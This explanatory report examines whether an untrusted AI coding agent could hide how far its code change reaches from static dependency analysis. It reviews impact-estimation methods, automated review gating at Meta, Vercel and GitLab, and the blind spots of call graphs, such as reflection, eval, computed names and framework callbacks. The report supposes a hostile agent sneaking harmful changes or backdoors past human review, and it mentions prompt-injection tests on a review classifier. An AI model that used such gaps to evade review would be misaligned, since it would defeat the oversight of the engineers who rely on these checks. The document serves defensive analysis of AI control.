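# Can an untrusted coding agent hide a change's true reach from static dependency analysis?

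## What is a change's reach, and how do tools estimate it?

Change impact analysis is the practice of working out which parts of a program a change can affect. A program consists largely of functions, named pieces of code that call one another, so an edit to one function can alter what others do even if their text hasn't changed. For example, an edit to the code that reads files may break every feature that opens one. In *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing*, Musco, Monperrus and Preux (2016) define the problem as finding the other elements of a program that a change to a given element affects.

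Developers use the list to choose which tests to rerun, which code to update and which colleagues to warn. In a thesis on a video game company with more than 18,000 employees, Meidani (2022) found that 41% of the code changes studied affected other teams' work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI coding assistants produce code faster than people can review it. Some teams now also use estimates of impact to help decide which changes a person reads.

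The *reach* of a change, written T below, is the set of program parts whose behaviour can differ because of it. An *impact estimate*, written E, is a tool's prediction of T. Industry writing often calls it the blast radius. A programmer acting in good faith gains nothing from a gap between E and T, but a hostile AI agent might gain a lot, since a change with a large reach and a small estimate could go through with little human attention. Whether an agent could create such a gap depends first on where E comes from.

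The estimate mostly comes from *static analysis*, which is reasoning about a program from its text or compiled form without running it. The alternative, running the tests to see what breaks, is more precise but slower, and it reveals only what the tests exercise.

### The graphs that tools walk

A *call graph* shows which functions can call which others. Each function is a node, and an arrow, or *edge*, runs from it to each function it can call. In an example from Musco and colleagues, the function `drawSquare` calls `drawLine`. An edit to `drawLine` may make squares come out wrong, so the effect travels backwards along the arrow. To estimate an edit's reach, a tool starts with the edited function, adds every function that can call it, then every function that can call those, and so on until there are no more to add.

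Some tools stop after one round. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) starts from only the direct callers of an edited method and the methods it calls directly. Including the called methods makes sense because the edited method may pass them different data, which a search that follows only callers would miss.

A tool's designers have some choice over which arrows to include in the graph. In an object-oriented language such as Java, several classes can each have their own version of a method, so `shape.draw()` may run the circle's version or the square's, depending on what `shape` holds at that moment. *Class hierarchy analysis* adds an arrow to every version that the class definitions permit. Functions can also influence each other without a call, when one writes a stored value that another reads, and a tool can include or omit arrows for this.

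A *module or package graph* has larger nodes, each of which is a file, a module, or a package that other projects can install. An arrow means that one node relies on another. Tools can build such a graph from the import lines in source files or from projects' package lists. The code-hosting site GitHub builds its graph mainly from manifest and lock files, which record the packages a project requires and the versions it gets. A backward walk follows a repository's dependents (what relies on it), which GitHub shows alongside its dependencies (what it relies on), according to *About the dependency graph*.

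Estimates of a change's reach tend to be larger when the dependency graph has larger nodes. Tereshenkov (2025), in *The anatomy of a dependency graph*, describes a package called `shared` that contains two files, `service.ts` and `cluster.ts`. The tests of package A use only `service.ts`, and the tests of package B use only `cluster.ts`. In a graph of files, an edit to `service.ts` affects only the tests of A. In a graph of packages, both A and B depend on `shared`, so an edit to either file counts as affecting the tests of both packages.

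Package graphs and call graphs can give very different estimates of reach. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, examined 3 million releases of packages on Maven, a large public repository for Java. About 1.1 million of them had a known security flaw somewhere among their direct or indirect dependencies, but when the researchers built call graphs, they found a chain of calls to the flawed code in only 1.2% of those releases. The two methods also ranked flaws differently. A flaw in the package `netty-codec-http` reached 142,177 releases by the package graph and 90 by the call graph, while one in `dom4j` reached 47,820 and 1,438. Mir and colleagues conclude that package graphs badly overestimate the danger. That is probably right, but the call-graph figures are also estimates, because an affected release counts as unaffected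 if its call graph is missing a call on the path to the flawed code.

A *build-target graph* belongs to a build system, the software that turns source files into programs and runs their tests. Its nodes, called *targets*, are things to build or test, such as a library, an application or a group of tests. In the documentation of Bazel, Google's build system, target A depends on target B if A needs B at build time or run time. Bazel's query guide suggests the command `rdeps(u, x)` for finding what an edit to x might break. The command searches only u and its dependencies for targets that depend on x, so it misses any that lie elsewhere. Buck2, Meta's build system, also lets developers query its graph for the potential impact of a change.

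Tinder's *bazel-diff* produces a similar list by comparing a fingerprint of every target before and after the change. It computes each fingerprint from the target's own files and settings and the fingerprints of everything the target depends on. An edit to one file therefore alters the fingerprint of every target that relies on the file, directly or indirectly, and the tool lists the targets whose fingerprints differ. It can also report distance: 0 for a target whose own files or settings changed, 1 for a target that depends on it, and so on. According to the documentation, when such a list is wrong, tests may be broken at a commit where nobody ran them, and people stop trusting the system.

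Build tools differ in how precisely they select the tasks a change affects. Up to version 23, Nx, a build tool popular in JavaScript projects, selected every task of a changed project and of every project that depended on it. Version 24 selects tasks individually, based on their inputs. Suppose an application depends on a library of buttons, and somebody edits one of the library's test files. The old rule selects the builds and tests of both the library and the application, while the new one selects only the library's tests, because no other task takes that file as an input.

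People write much of a build graph by hand, so it can omit dependencies that a graph drawn from the code would include. Bazel's documentation distinguishes declared dependencies from actual ones and requires the declared graph to contain the actual graph. In its example, package `a` uses package `b`, and `b` uses `c`. A programmer then uses `c` directly in `a` without declaring it, and the build still works because `a` gets `c` through `b`. When somebody later removes `b`'s use of `c`, `a` fails, even though the declared graph no longer has a path from `a` to `c`. Bazel checks for missing declarations, but according to its documentation the check cannot catch every case. Nx has an optional feature that instead selects tasks by the files each one read in earlier runs.

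### Soundness, recall and precision

Bazel's rule that the declared graph must contain the actual one is an example of soundness. An estimate is *sound* if E contains T, meaning that it includes everything the change can affect. Yannis Smaragdakis of the University of Athens calls any program analysis sound if its claims imply the truth. For example, if a sound analyzer lists the methods that a call may run, the call never runs any other method. The claim behind an impact estimate is that everything off the list will behave as it did before, and a reviewer who reads only what is on the list relies on that claim.

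Soundness is all or nothing. Two ratios measure how close an unsound estimate comes and how much padding it contains:

- Recall = |E ∩ T| / |T|, the share of the real reach that the estimate includes.
- Precision = |E ∩ T| / |E|, the share of the estimate that is real.

The bars give the number of members in a set, and E ∩ T is the set of items in both E and T. A sound estimate has a recall of 100%. Listing the entire program is sound for every change but useless, so recall is always reported with precision. Any tool can identify the edited item, so *Evaluating Heuristics for Iterative Impact Analysis* (2019) removes it from both sets before counting, as does the example below.

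A small online shop's program might have a function called `format_price` that turns a number into text such as "£12.50". The product label and the cart total call it directly, the product page calls the label, and the cart page calls the total. These four direct or indirect callers are all visible in the code. An invoice plugin also calls `format_price`, but it stores the function's name as text and uses it to look the function up while the program runs, a technique called *reflection*. Five more functions depend on the plugin. They preview, print, email and archive invoices and draw up the monthly statement.

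Now someone edits `format_price` to round to whole pounds. Ten functions can behave differently: the four callers, the plugin, and the five functions that depend on the plugin. The program has 20 call edges, ten of them in unrelated code such as search and log-in. The tool finds every edge except the one from the plugin to `format_price`. Its backward walk reaches the label and the total, then the two pages, and stops.

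| What one counts | Real | Found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call edges in the program | 20 | 19 | Edge recall 95% |
| Functions the edit can affect | 10 | 4 | Impact recall 40% |

The tool has the five edges that lead to the plugin, but it never uses them because its walk never reaches the plugin. All four functions on the list are affected, so precision is 100%, and anyone who checked the estimate entry by entry would find no mistake.

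The location of a missing edge matters far more than the number of missing edges. If the tool had missed the edge from the cart page to the cart total instead, edge recall would still be 95%, but impact recall would be 90%, with nine of the ten functions found. A missing edge in the log-in code would not have affected this estimate. A coarser graph might have avoided the error. If the shop's build files declare that the invoice target depends on the target containing `format_price`, a build-target graph lists the invoice code and anything else in the invoice target.

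Helm, Keidel and colleagues, in *Total Recall?* (2024), warn that researchers have often taken the smaller of two call graphs to be the more precise, when it may be smaller only because it omits real calls. A short impact estimate is ambiguous in the same way. If it lists four functions, the edit may affect only those four, or the tool may have missed others because the graph lacked the calls leading to them.

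### What counts as the truth

T is given in the shop example, but nobody has the full list for a real program. Helm and colleagues define the true call graph as every call that occurs in any possible run from a program's starting points. No algorithm can compute that in general, since a program may have infinitely many runs, so they instead record the calls in a large and growing collection of real runs. Because every recorded call is real, precision measured against this sample can't be too high, though it can be too low. Measured recall can be wrong in either direction, because the static graph may or may not contain the calls missing from the sample.

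Musco and colleagues made 17,000 altered versions of ten Java projects, each with one small edit such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and treated the tests that then failed as the edit's actual impact. They compared these with the tests that a backward walk predicted. Richer graphs missed less. Class hierarchy analysis raised the share of edits with no missed test by about 15 percentage points on average, and arrows for stored values added another 5. For edits to comparison signs in Google's Gson library, class hierarchy analysis raised that share from 36% to 93%. But precision fell as the graphs gained arrows, and a basic graph with neither addition struck the best balance between precision and recall. Choosing a graph by that balance is sensible for a team that wants to save time on testing, but not for a team worried about sabotage, because one missed function could do much more harm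 than a dozen false alarms.

A change can also reach functions whose tests still pass. In an example from the same paper, someone alters a multiplication function, `mul`. The tests of `mul` fail, and so do those of a function that calls it by reflection, which the walk misses. A power function makes an ordinary call to `mul`, but its test passes, so the paper scores it as a false alarm. By the definition of reach, the power function may be within the change's reach, because it can behave differently and its test may not have tried a number that shows the difference.

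Stengg and colleagues used an even narrower standard. In 263 past bug fixes from 22 Java projects, they marked code as impacted only if developers had to write or rewrite it because of the main fix. This is hard to judge even for experienced people. When three of the researchers labelled the same 100 fixes, any two of them had about half of their impacted code in common. Measured against the final labels, a list of direct neighbours in the code had a precision of 15.8% and a recall of 23.5%. Three cooperating AI agents, running on the inexpensive model Gemini 2.5 Flash, added and removed items from the list, which raised precision to 32.9% and recall to 33.8%.

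Those low numbers do not mean that static analysis finds a quarter of a change's reach. The list went only one step out from each edit, and a function can behave differently without anyone rewriting it, as the shop's cart page does when prices lose their pence. Any published recall figure likewise depends on what the tool was supposed to find.

### Reach and behaviour

An estimate of reach covers where a change can have effects, not what those effects are. An edit to `format_price` could round to whole pounds, write "GBP" in place of the pound sign, or show every price as zero. All three edits can affect the same ten functions, and the tool above gives all three the same estimate of four. Distance in a build graph doesn't measure severity either, since a target three steps from an edit may be affected more than the nearest one.

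The definition of T involves both notions, which is why exact answers are so hard to get. Stengg and colleagues mention an edit that changes the order of the items in a list returned by a method. The edit breaks a caller that relies on the old order but not one that only counts the items. The second caller is therefore outside the change's reach, yet it has the same arrow in the call graph as the first. To exclude it, a tool would have to understand what the caller does with the result. The call graph doesn't contain that information, so tools usually include both callers and accept the loss of precision.

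A change with a small reach can therefore still be harmful, even if the reach is measured correctly. For example, a function that deletes old backups may have only one caller. If an edit makes it delete new backups too, the edit reaches very few functions, and an estimate that lists exactly those functions has perfect recall and precision.

### The untrusted author

An *untrusted agent* is an AI system that writes code and may be honest, but whose users do not rely on its honesty. Throughout, the threat model, meaning the assumption about what a hostile author can and cannot do, is that the agent chooses the content of the change but does not run the analyzer. It also cannot tamper with the analyzer's code, settings or output, or with the rule that turns an estimate into a decision about review.

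This rules out break-ins, forged reports and submitting version after version to see which scores lowest, so the agent can act only through the code. It can still use general knowledge. The documentation of Bazel and Nx is public, as is the research on what call graphs miss, so a capable coding model may well know both. E can fall short of T because the analyzer's graph lacks a dependency that the change involves, or because the walk does not follow one that the graph contains. For example, the walk may stop after one step, go only backwards or search only some of the targets.

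## Where do risk and impact estimates already decide which changes a person reads?

A gap between E and T is useful to a hostile agent only if somebody acts on E. Several software companies now use an automated judgement to decide whether a person must read a change before it is merged into the main code. Meta described its system, RADAR, in May 2026, a month after the hosting company Vercel described a smaller one. GitLab, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code, is building another.

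According to their published accounts, Meta assesses changes with a model trained on past incidents and a language model that reviews the code, Vercel uses a language model and a few fixed rules, and neither works out a change's reach from a dependency graph. GitLab's design does count what a change affects, but it isn't finished.

The practice is spreading. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI fully approves 19.2% of the company's pull requests (proposed changes). PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has begun to let an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source take on RADAR.

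### Meta's RADAR

Engineers at Meta call a proposed change a *diff* and say it *lands* when it joins the codebase. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that diffs per developer rose by 51% in one year, and they attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. Diffs also roughly doubled in length, and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, is a series of filters. A diff that fails any of them goes to a person. The conditions depend on who or what wrote it:

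| Source of the diff | What qualifies the source | Risk score needed | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that makes the same edit everywhere | Approval of the script itself | None | No |
| Script that uses AI to write each edit | Review of its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Meta's coding agent, RACER | Clean record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% for approved tasks | Yes |
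| Employee | Suitable role, experience and on-call duty | Safest 5% | Yes |

These thresholds are defaults, and each organisation within Meta can set its own. One has relaxed the limit for automated sources so far that the score no longer filters their diffs, and the decision depends on the language model and the other checks.

RACER works from *runbooks*, prepared prompts for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. It also needs a minimum number of landed diffs, few later reverts, and few rejections by human reviewers. Daily limits range from 10 to 2,000 diffs. Two runbooks that produce identical edits could be treated differently because one has a worse record.

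Regardless of who wrote the diff, RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under American financial-reporting law, and anything that already requires extra reviewers. It also checks employees' diffs against lists of forbidden phrases and file names, which cover certain configuration files.

The language-model reviewer then sorts each part of the diff into categories. Formatting, added tests, extra logging and the removal of unused code count as safe. Logic errors, security holes and large structural changes count as risks. To approve a diff automatically, the model must place every part in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

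The diff then goes through automated validation. If an AI-written diff passes, it waits for a set period before it lands, and a person can reject it during that time. An employee's diff can land immediately with human review afterwards, or with no human review if it also meets a stricter standard.

### What goes into the Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score predicts how likely a diff, or code change, is to cause a production incident, a serious fault in a running service. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) traces the score to code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when Meta stopped most changes from landing. The score let safer diffs through during these freezes. Meta (2025) reports that the score now has 19 uses across the company.

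The version then in production was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted features. Its features included how many lines and files the diff changed, how complex those files were, how often the author had landed code, and whether the same file or folder had been involved in an earlier incident. None came from a call graph or a dependency graph. The feature closest to measuring a change's reach was a marker for files that belong to a critical service.

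Abreu and colleagues then trained language models on the diff's title, its test plan and the changed code. The training data held 855,282 diffs, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. When they ranked a later set of diffs by risk, the best language model placed 42.3% of the incident-causing diffs in the top 10%, compared with 27.9% for the regression. That is a large improvement for such a rare event, but the language model still ranked more than half of the harmful diffs below the top 10%. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version, which uses a larger model and adds the author's summary to the input.

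In the shop example, a model with those inputs would get the edited lines of `format_price` and the author's description. It would not get a list of callers, including the four that static analysis finds and the plugin that static analysis misses. It might still give a high score because earlier edits to price formatting had caused trouble. A missing edge in a call graph therefore has no direct effect on this kind of estimate. The score depends on how the change looks, and the author writes most of what the model receives.

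Amazon's Prime Video also uses a language model to extract features from the diff for its risk model. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), which presents the risk model, describes the removal of language-specific static analysis as a practical benefit. That makes sense for a company with code in many languages, since one prompt can replace a separate analyzer for each.

### RADAR's safety record

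RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them. The reviewed diffs caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often as other diffs, and engineers reverted them one-third as often. If other diffs cause incidents at the rate Liu and colleagues give for Meta, about two per thousand, then the rate for RADAR-reviewed diffs is roughly one in 25,000.

RADAR's filters pick out diffs that are unlikely to cause trouble, so those diffs should do better whoever reviews them. Their better results therefore don't show that automated review is fifty times safer than human review, and Adams and colleagues say their estimate is not causal.

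Selecting diffs by risk score alone can produce a large gap in incident rates. Abreu and colleagues tested their best model on 181,052 diffs from an earlier period, when peer review was standard at Meta. The half that the model ranked as riskier contained about 270 of the 305 diffs that caused incidents, nearly eight times as many as the safer half. RADAR also uses exclusions, track records and a second model, so a much larger gap would not be surprising even if automated review caught nothing that people miss.

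Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. First, the published rates cover the diffs that RADAR reviewed, about 200,000 more than it landed. If some of those never landed at all, counting them would lower the rate, because they could not have caused an incident. Second, Meta relaxed a threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not suffer, but they give only pooled rates, so a reader can't compare the periods before and after the change.

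In an experiment described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026), Meta took more than 15,000 diffs from the riskiest 5% and randomly chose which would get an additional reviewer and a warning to the author. With this extra attention, the share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. Because the assignment was random, the extra attention probably caused the improvement, although a lower risk score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents. A similar test of RADAR would send a random half of the diffs it approves to human reviewers, but incidents are so rare that the test would need an enormous sample.

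Adams and colleagues track reverts and incidents, neither of which records what the author intended, so none of this measures deception. Sabotage at Meta that caused an outage would appear in the data as an ordinary incident, and sabotage that nobody noticed would appear as a safe change. The employees and automated sources in the study had also already met Meta's conditions for trust. A low score is therefore evidence that a diff resembles past changes that caused no known trouble, but it is much weaker evidence that a diff is safe when its author wants to cause harm.

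*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that uses the same measure, aiming for the least human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents. That target is reasonable for honest mistakes, which tend to break something eventually, but a backdoor, or hidden way into a system, might never break anything.

### Vercel's classifier

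Vercel tried automatic approval on one large repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, and each one used to need a person's approval. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) found in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that reviewers had approved over half of these pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes.

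The replacement is a classifier, running on Google's Gemini model, that receives the changed lines, title and description of each pull request and labels it high or low risk. It is meant to label changes to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity as high risk. It is meant to label styling, documentation, tests, *refactors* (which reorganise code without changing what it does) and switched-off features as low risk. The model must quote lines from the change before it chooses a label, and if it finds no evidence of risk, the label is low. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that touches 100 or more files counts as high risk, and changes to certain protected files require a human reviewer.

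The classifier sorts changes mainly by subject and doesn't calculate a "blast radius", although the post uses that term to contrast a documentation fix with an authentication change. It could label a refactor of a shared function low risk even if the change reached half the program, and it would label a tiny edit to the log-in page high risk. Subject may well be a better guide to severity than a count of affected functions. The classifier also makes mistakes, marking 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes as low risk.

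During the trial, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped human review, and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted 2 (0.39%) of another 513 low-risk pull requests that people did review. Vercel concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, which is true, but the numbers are small. By Vercel's own calculation, the real revert rate without review could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% with review. The groups were also not randomly assigned. People could still choose to review low-risk changes, so the reviewed group may have contained the ones somebody was unsure about.

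Vercel is also reporting on its own product, since it offers customers both the reviewing agent and the service that carries its requests. To its credit, it set conditions in advance for stopping the trial, including a revert rate above 5.1%. It also reports that the only rollback following an incident involved a change that the classifier had marked high risk and a person had then approved, which complicates the view that human review would have been safer.

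Vercel has thought about hostile authors more than most. It labels pull requests from first-time contributors and placeholder accounts but never approves them automatically. This rule depends on the account, though, so an AI agent working through an established employee's account would presumably count as trusted. Vercel also strips invisible characters from the classifier's input and, on every release, tests the classifier against three kinds of *prompt injection*, text planted in a change to give the model instructions.

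Those tests check whether an author can take control of the classifier, but not whether it would detect harmful code that contains no instructions and looks routine. The post describes the worst result of a successful attack as the automatic approval of one low-risk pull request. That seems to understate the risk, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low risk. The 671 results don't show whether the classifier would catch such a change, because they come from accounts that Vercel trusted, and the company reports no attempts at deception among them.

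### GitLab's planned assessment

Of the three designs, GitLab's is the closest to the impact estimates that static analysis produces. *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* proposes rating the risk of every merge request (GitLab's term for a proposed change) as low, medium, high or critical. One of the most heavily weighted signals is the blast radius, the number of services and other consumers that the change affects. The tool would count these using Orbit, GitLab's graph of definitions and calls, or estimate the number from file paths where Orbit isn't available.

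The two methods could produce quite different results, since a path rule might treat every edit in a shared library's folder as far-reaching, whatever the edit does. GitLab's open questions include how much the methods differ in accuracy and whether Orbit should eventually be required.

Other signals include past failures and incidents in the affected code, its test coverage, the author's history with the files, and whether an AI assistant wrote most of the change. The tool would detect AI authorship from the account that submitted the change, so it would have the same problem as Vercel's rule when an agent uses a person's account.

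The plan also sets minimum levels for sensitive areas. Changes to authentication, database structure, personal data or infrastructure would be at least high, and changes to cryptography or payments would be critical. The final level is the larger of two values:

final level = max(level from the weighted signals, minimum for the area)

Suppose a three-line edit to the log-in code affects only one service. The weighted signals might rate it low, but the minimum for log-in code raises the rating to high. This is a sensible way to handle harmful changes with a small reach, because a short list of affected services can't lower the rating below the minimum. It works only if the tool recognises the area, which it would do from file paths, keywords and an interpretation of what the code does.

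For now, the level is meant only to inform reviewers. It would not block or approve a change, or alter how many people must read it. GitLab has left those decisions to a separate project. The assessment would run once, when the author opens the merge request or marks a draft as ready. If the author adds more code later, a note would show which version was assessed and how many additions have been made since.

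The feature does not work yet. According to an earlier tracking page, GitLab's *[FF] `duo_mr_risk_classification`*, staff were not to begin the rollout because nothing produced an assessment. According to GitLab's newer *MR Risk Assessment - Customer Zero*, a language model now answers fixed questions about each change and supplies evidence, and GitLab has written the code to turn the answers into a score. But the two are not connected, so every assessment stops at "queued" and no merge request shows a risk level. The scope of this first stage mentions signals from the changed lines and a list of sensitive areas, but not the call graph. GitLab plans to begin collecting most outcomes in the next stage, so there is no record yet of how the levels perform with either honest or deceptive authors.

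## Why do call graphs miss real calls?

GitLab's planned count of affected services would come from a call graph, so it could be only as complete as that graph. In the online shop, one missing edge hid six of the ten functions that an edit to `format_price` affects. Call graphs miss such edges partly because of a mathematical limit and partly because toolmakers choose to leave some calls out.

No algorithm can compute the exact set of possible calls for an arbitrary program, as Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*. To see why, suppose we add a call to a new function, `done`, at the end of any program. The program calls `done` only if everything before that call finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether the call happens could therefore determine whether any given program finishes.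 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the problem is *undecidable*.

Undecidability means no tool can compute an exact call graph for every program, but a tool can compute a sound one by including every call that might happen, along with many that can't. It can also leave out the calls that are hard to determine. Alternatively, a language's designers can forbid the features that make calls hard to determine. Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness*, observe that a sound type system, which rejects some programs before they run, relies on this kind of restriction. Java, Python and JavaScript allow these features, so people who build analyzers for them have to choose between including too many calls and missing some.

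### The soundiness manifesto

Livshits, Sridharan and eight colleagues could not name one realistic whole-program analyzer that avoids deliberately unsound choices (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015). They coined the word *soundy* for a tool that covers all possible behaviour of most language features but knowingly leaves out some behaviour of a few difficult ones. The features that tools commonly ignore include pointer arithmetic in C, reflection in Java, and JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code. These features are common, and according to the paper, very few large JavaScript programs do without an occasional `eval`.

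The reason they give for the omissions is that a sound treatment of these features adds so many impossible calls that the analysis becomes very imprecise, and its results then grow too large to compute. They consider the omissions acceptable for many uses, including code completion, bug-finding and security analysis.

That argument holds for a tool that only adds findings, since a bug finder that misses some bugs is still worth running. It is weaker when people stop looking at whatever the tool leaves out. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) describes a "not reachable" verdict as an instruction to stop looking at the code. A function's absence from an impact estimate can have the same effect.

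The manifesto also asks researchers to state which features an analysis leaves out and to check how much the omission matters. Its account of common practice is the testimony of ten experts, not a survey. They asked other specialists for a reliable study of how often C and C++ programs use the dangerous features, and nobody could point to one.

### Code that a program chooses by name

The shop's invoice plugin finds `format_price` through reflection. Programmers use reflection for ordinary reasons, such as letting other companies add plugins without changing the main program.

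In a Java example from Rafieian and colleagues, a program stores the text "Target" in a variable and passes the variable to `Class.forName`, which returns the class of that name. The program then creates an object of that class and calls its `hello` method. OPAL, a Java analyzer, misses the call to `hello` even with all its reflection settings on, because the relevant part of its code accepts a class name only if it is a constant and otherwise returns nothing. OPAL could have resolved the call if the programmer had written `Class.forName("Target")`.

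A person can tell at a glance that the variable never holds anything else, so undecidability doesn't explain this miss. OPAL has no rule for this case. Other programs get the name from outside their source code. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (Li, Tan and Xue, 2017) mentions names that a program reads from a configuration file or retrieves from the internet. A tool that reads only the source cannot recover these names.

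JavaScript programs often look up an object's *properties*, the named values it holds, using names computed at run time. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, an object `obj` holds one function under the name `MyName` and another under `MyPhone`. The analyzer finds the call `obj.MyName()` because the name is in the source. It misses `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`, where the program joins two pieces of text to make the name. Computed names like this accounted for 70% of missed calls in the web applications they studied. Laursen, Xu and Møller report in *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* that leading JavaScript analyzers mostly ignore such accesses to stay fast and precise.

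A program can also compute the name of a file to load. A Python program that greets people in several languages might keep each language in its own file and load one with `importlib.import_module("greetings_" + language)`. The name `greetings_fr` appears nowhere in the source. This affects module graphs as well as call graphs. A graph built from import lines has no arrow to the French file, so an edit to the French greetings appears to affect nothing else. In their survey of earlier research, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski note that computed names have sometimes caused analyzers to drop entire JavaScript modules.

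`eval` runs text as code, so the code may not exist until the program runs. A web page might use it for a calculator that evaluates whatever the visitor types. If a visitor types `average(4, 8)`, the page calls its own `average` function, although that call appears nowhere in its source. According to Livshits and colleagues, a practical analyzer may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the text in advance.

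### Calls that are not written as calls

Some calls don't look like calls in the source. In Python, `cart.total` looks like it reads a stored number, but it may run a function that adds up the prices. A `with` block, which programmers use to open something and make sure it closes, runs one function when it starts and another when it ends.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski wrote 27 small Python programs to test Joern, an open-source code analyzer. The October 2026 release missed at least one expected call in 18 of them, including calls that Python makes implicitly for property reads and `with` blocks. It also missed a call to a function that a program had looked up in a table. The programs imitate patterns that Joern had already missed in real software, so the count of 18 doesn't measure how common such gaps are.

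In Java, the virtual machine, the software that runs the program, makes some calls itself. After a program calls `start` on a *thread*, which lets the program do two things at once, the virtual machine calls the thread's `run` method. When the virtual machine loads a class, it runs the class's *static initializer*, which sets up values that all objects of the class share. An analyzer includes such calls only if its developers wrote rules for them.

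*Native code* is the part of a program that lies outside the language under analysis. Suppose a Java photo app shrinks pictures with a C library, which calls the app's `showProgress` method after each row of pixels. An analyzer that reads only Java finds no calls to `showProgress`. Toolmakers can fill some of these gaps with *models*, short descriptions of what the outside code does. Chakraborty and colleagues found that WALA, an analyzer from IBM Research, lacked models for various functions built into JavaScript and the browser. Adding them raised recall by up to five percentage points.

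Frameworks cause a similar problem on a larger scale. A *framework* is ready-made code to which developers add their own functions, and it controls when those functions run. The author of a weather app writes the function that runs when the screen opens, but Android calls it. *Call graph soundness in Android static analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) ran 13 static tools on 1,000 apps to measure how much code they leave out. In Python, the authentication package oauthenticator contains methods that the traitlets framework calls when the program reads a setting before anyone has set it. Joern's graph contained no path to those methods.

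### Objects rebuilt from data

*Serialization* turns objects into data that a program can save or send, and *deserialization* rebuilds the objects from that data. *Seneca* (Santos, Mirakhorli and Shokri, 2024) gives an example in which one Java program creates a pet shelter object holding a dog and a cat and writes it to a file. Another program reads the file and rebuilds the shelter.

While reading the file, Java automatically calls `readObject` in the cat's class and `readResolve` in the dog's class. The second program's source mentions neither animal and only reads an object and declares that the result is a shelter. If the file had held a shelter with only a cat, Java would not have called the dog's method. Which methods Java calls depends on the contents of the file, which a static analyzer doesn't have.

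An analyzer can still be sound here if it assumes the file may contain an object of any class that Java can rebuild. Santos and colleagues report that two simple algorithms do part of this but produce graphs with many calls that could never happen.

### Lambdas

A *lambda* is an unnamed function written inside other code, often to pass to another function. *Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) gives an example of a very short program on which two analyzers disagree. The program's main method creates a lambda, stores it in a variable `f` and runs it with `f.apply(1, true)`. The lambda calls the method `doSomething`. Anyone reading the program can tell that `doSomething` runs.

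The difficulty comes from the compiled code that both analyzers read. The compiled file names the method for an ordinary call, but for a lambda it contains an `invokedynamic` instruction, whose target Java works out when the program runs. WALA models this process and finds the call to `doSomething`. Soot, another widely used Java analyzer, links the instruction to a placeholder by default, so the lambda's body has no caller in the graph and Soot marks `doSomething` as unreachable. A backward walk from an edit to `doSomething` would stop at the lambda before reaching the main method.

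Soot was using class hierarchy analysis (CHA). WALA was using *rapid type analysis* (RTA), which starts from the same permitted versions of a method but keeps only those that belong to classes the program creates objects from. In theory, RTA can only remove arrows from the CHA graph, so it is odd that WALA found a real call that Soot missed. It did so because WALA's developers had written a rule for lambdas, while Soot's default settings had none.

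### The price of including everything

If a tool can't determine the target of a dynamic call, it can stay sound by assuming that the call may reach any function. In the shop, this would restore the missing edge from the invoice plugin to `format_price`, but it would also add an edge from the plugin to every other function. An edit to the log-in code would then appear to affect the monthly invoice statement.

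The extra entries would be tolerable for one plugin, but dynamic calls are often in code that much of a program uses. Suppose the shop has 200 functions besides `format_price`, the lookup by name is in a helper that records errors, and 180 of the 200, including the helper, can run that lookup. Every edit could then affect all 180. If the ten functions that an edit to `format_price` really affects are among them, the estimate has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10/180, or about 6%. An edit to almost any other function would produce nearly the same list, so the estimate would not help decide which edits need a reader.

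Reif (2021), in *Novel Approaches to Systematically Evaluating and Constructing Call Graphs for Java Software*, compared the call graphs that Soot and OPAL built for Xalan, a Java program that converts XML documents. Xalan has a helper method that receives a class name and loads that class by reflection. With Soot set to treat such calls conservatively, its RTA graph took almost 39 minutes to build and contained 58,560 methods, including those in Java's own libraries. OPAL took 22 seconds, but only 49 of the 6,834 methods in its graph belonged to Xalan, about 0.3% of the program. Reif traced the difference to that one use of reflection. Manual inspection showed that Soot's conservative setting had also added many calls that cannot happen.

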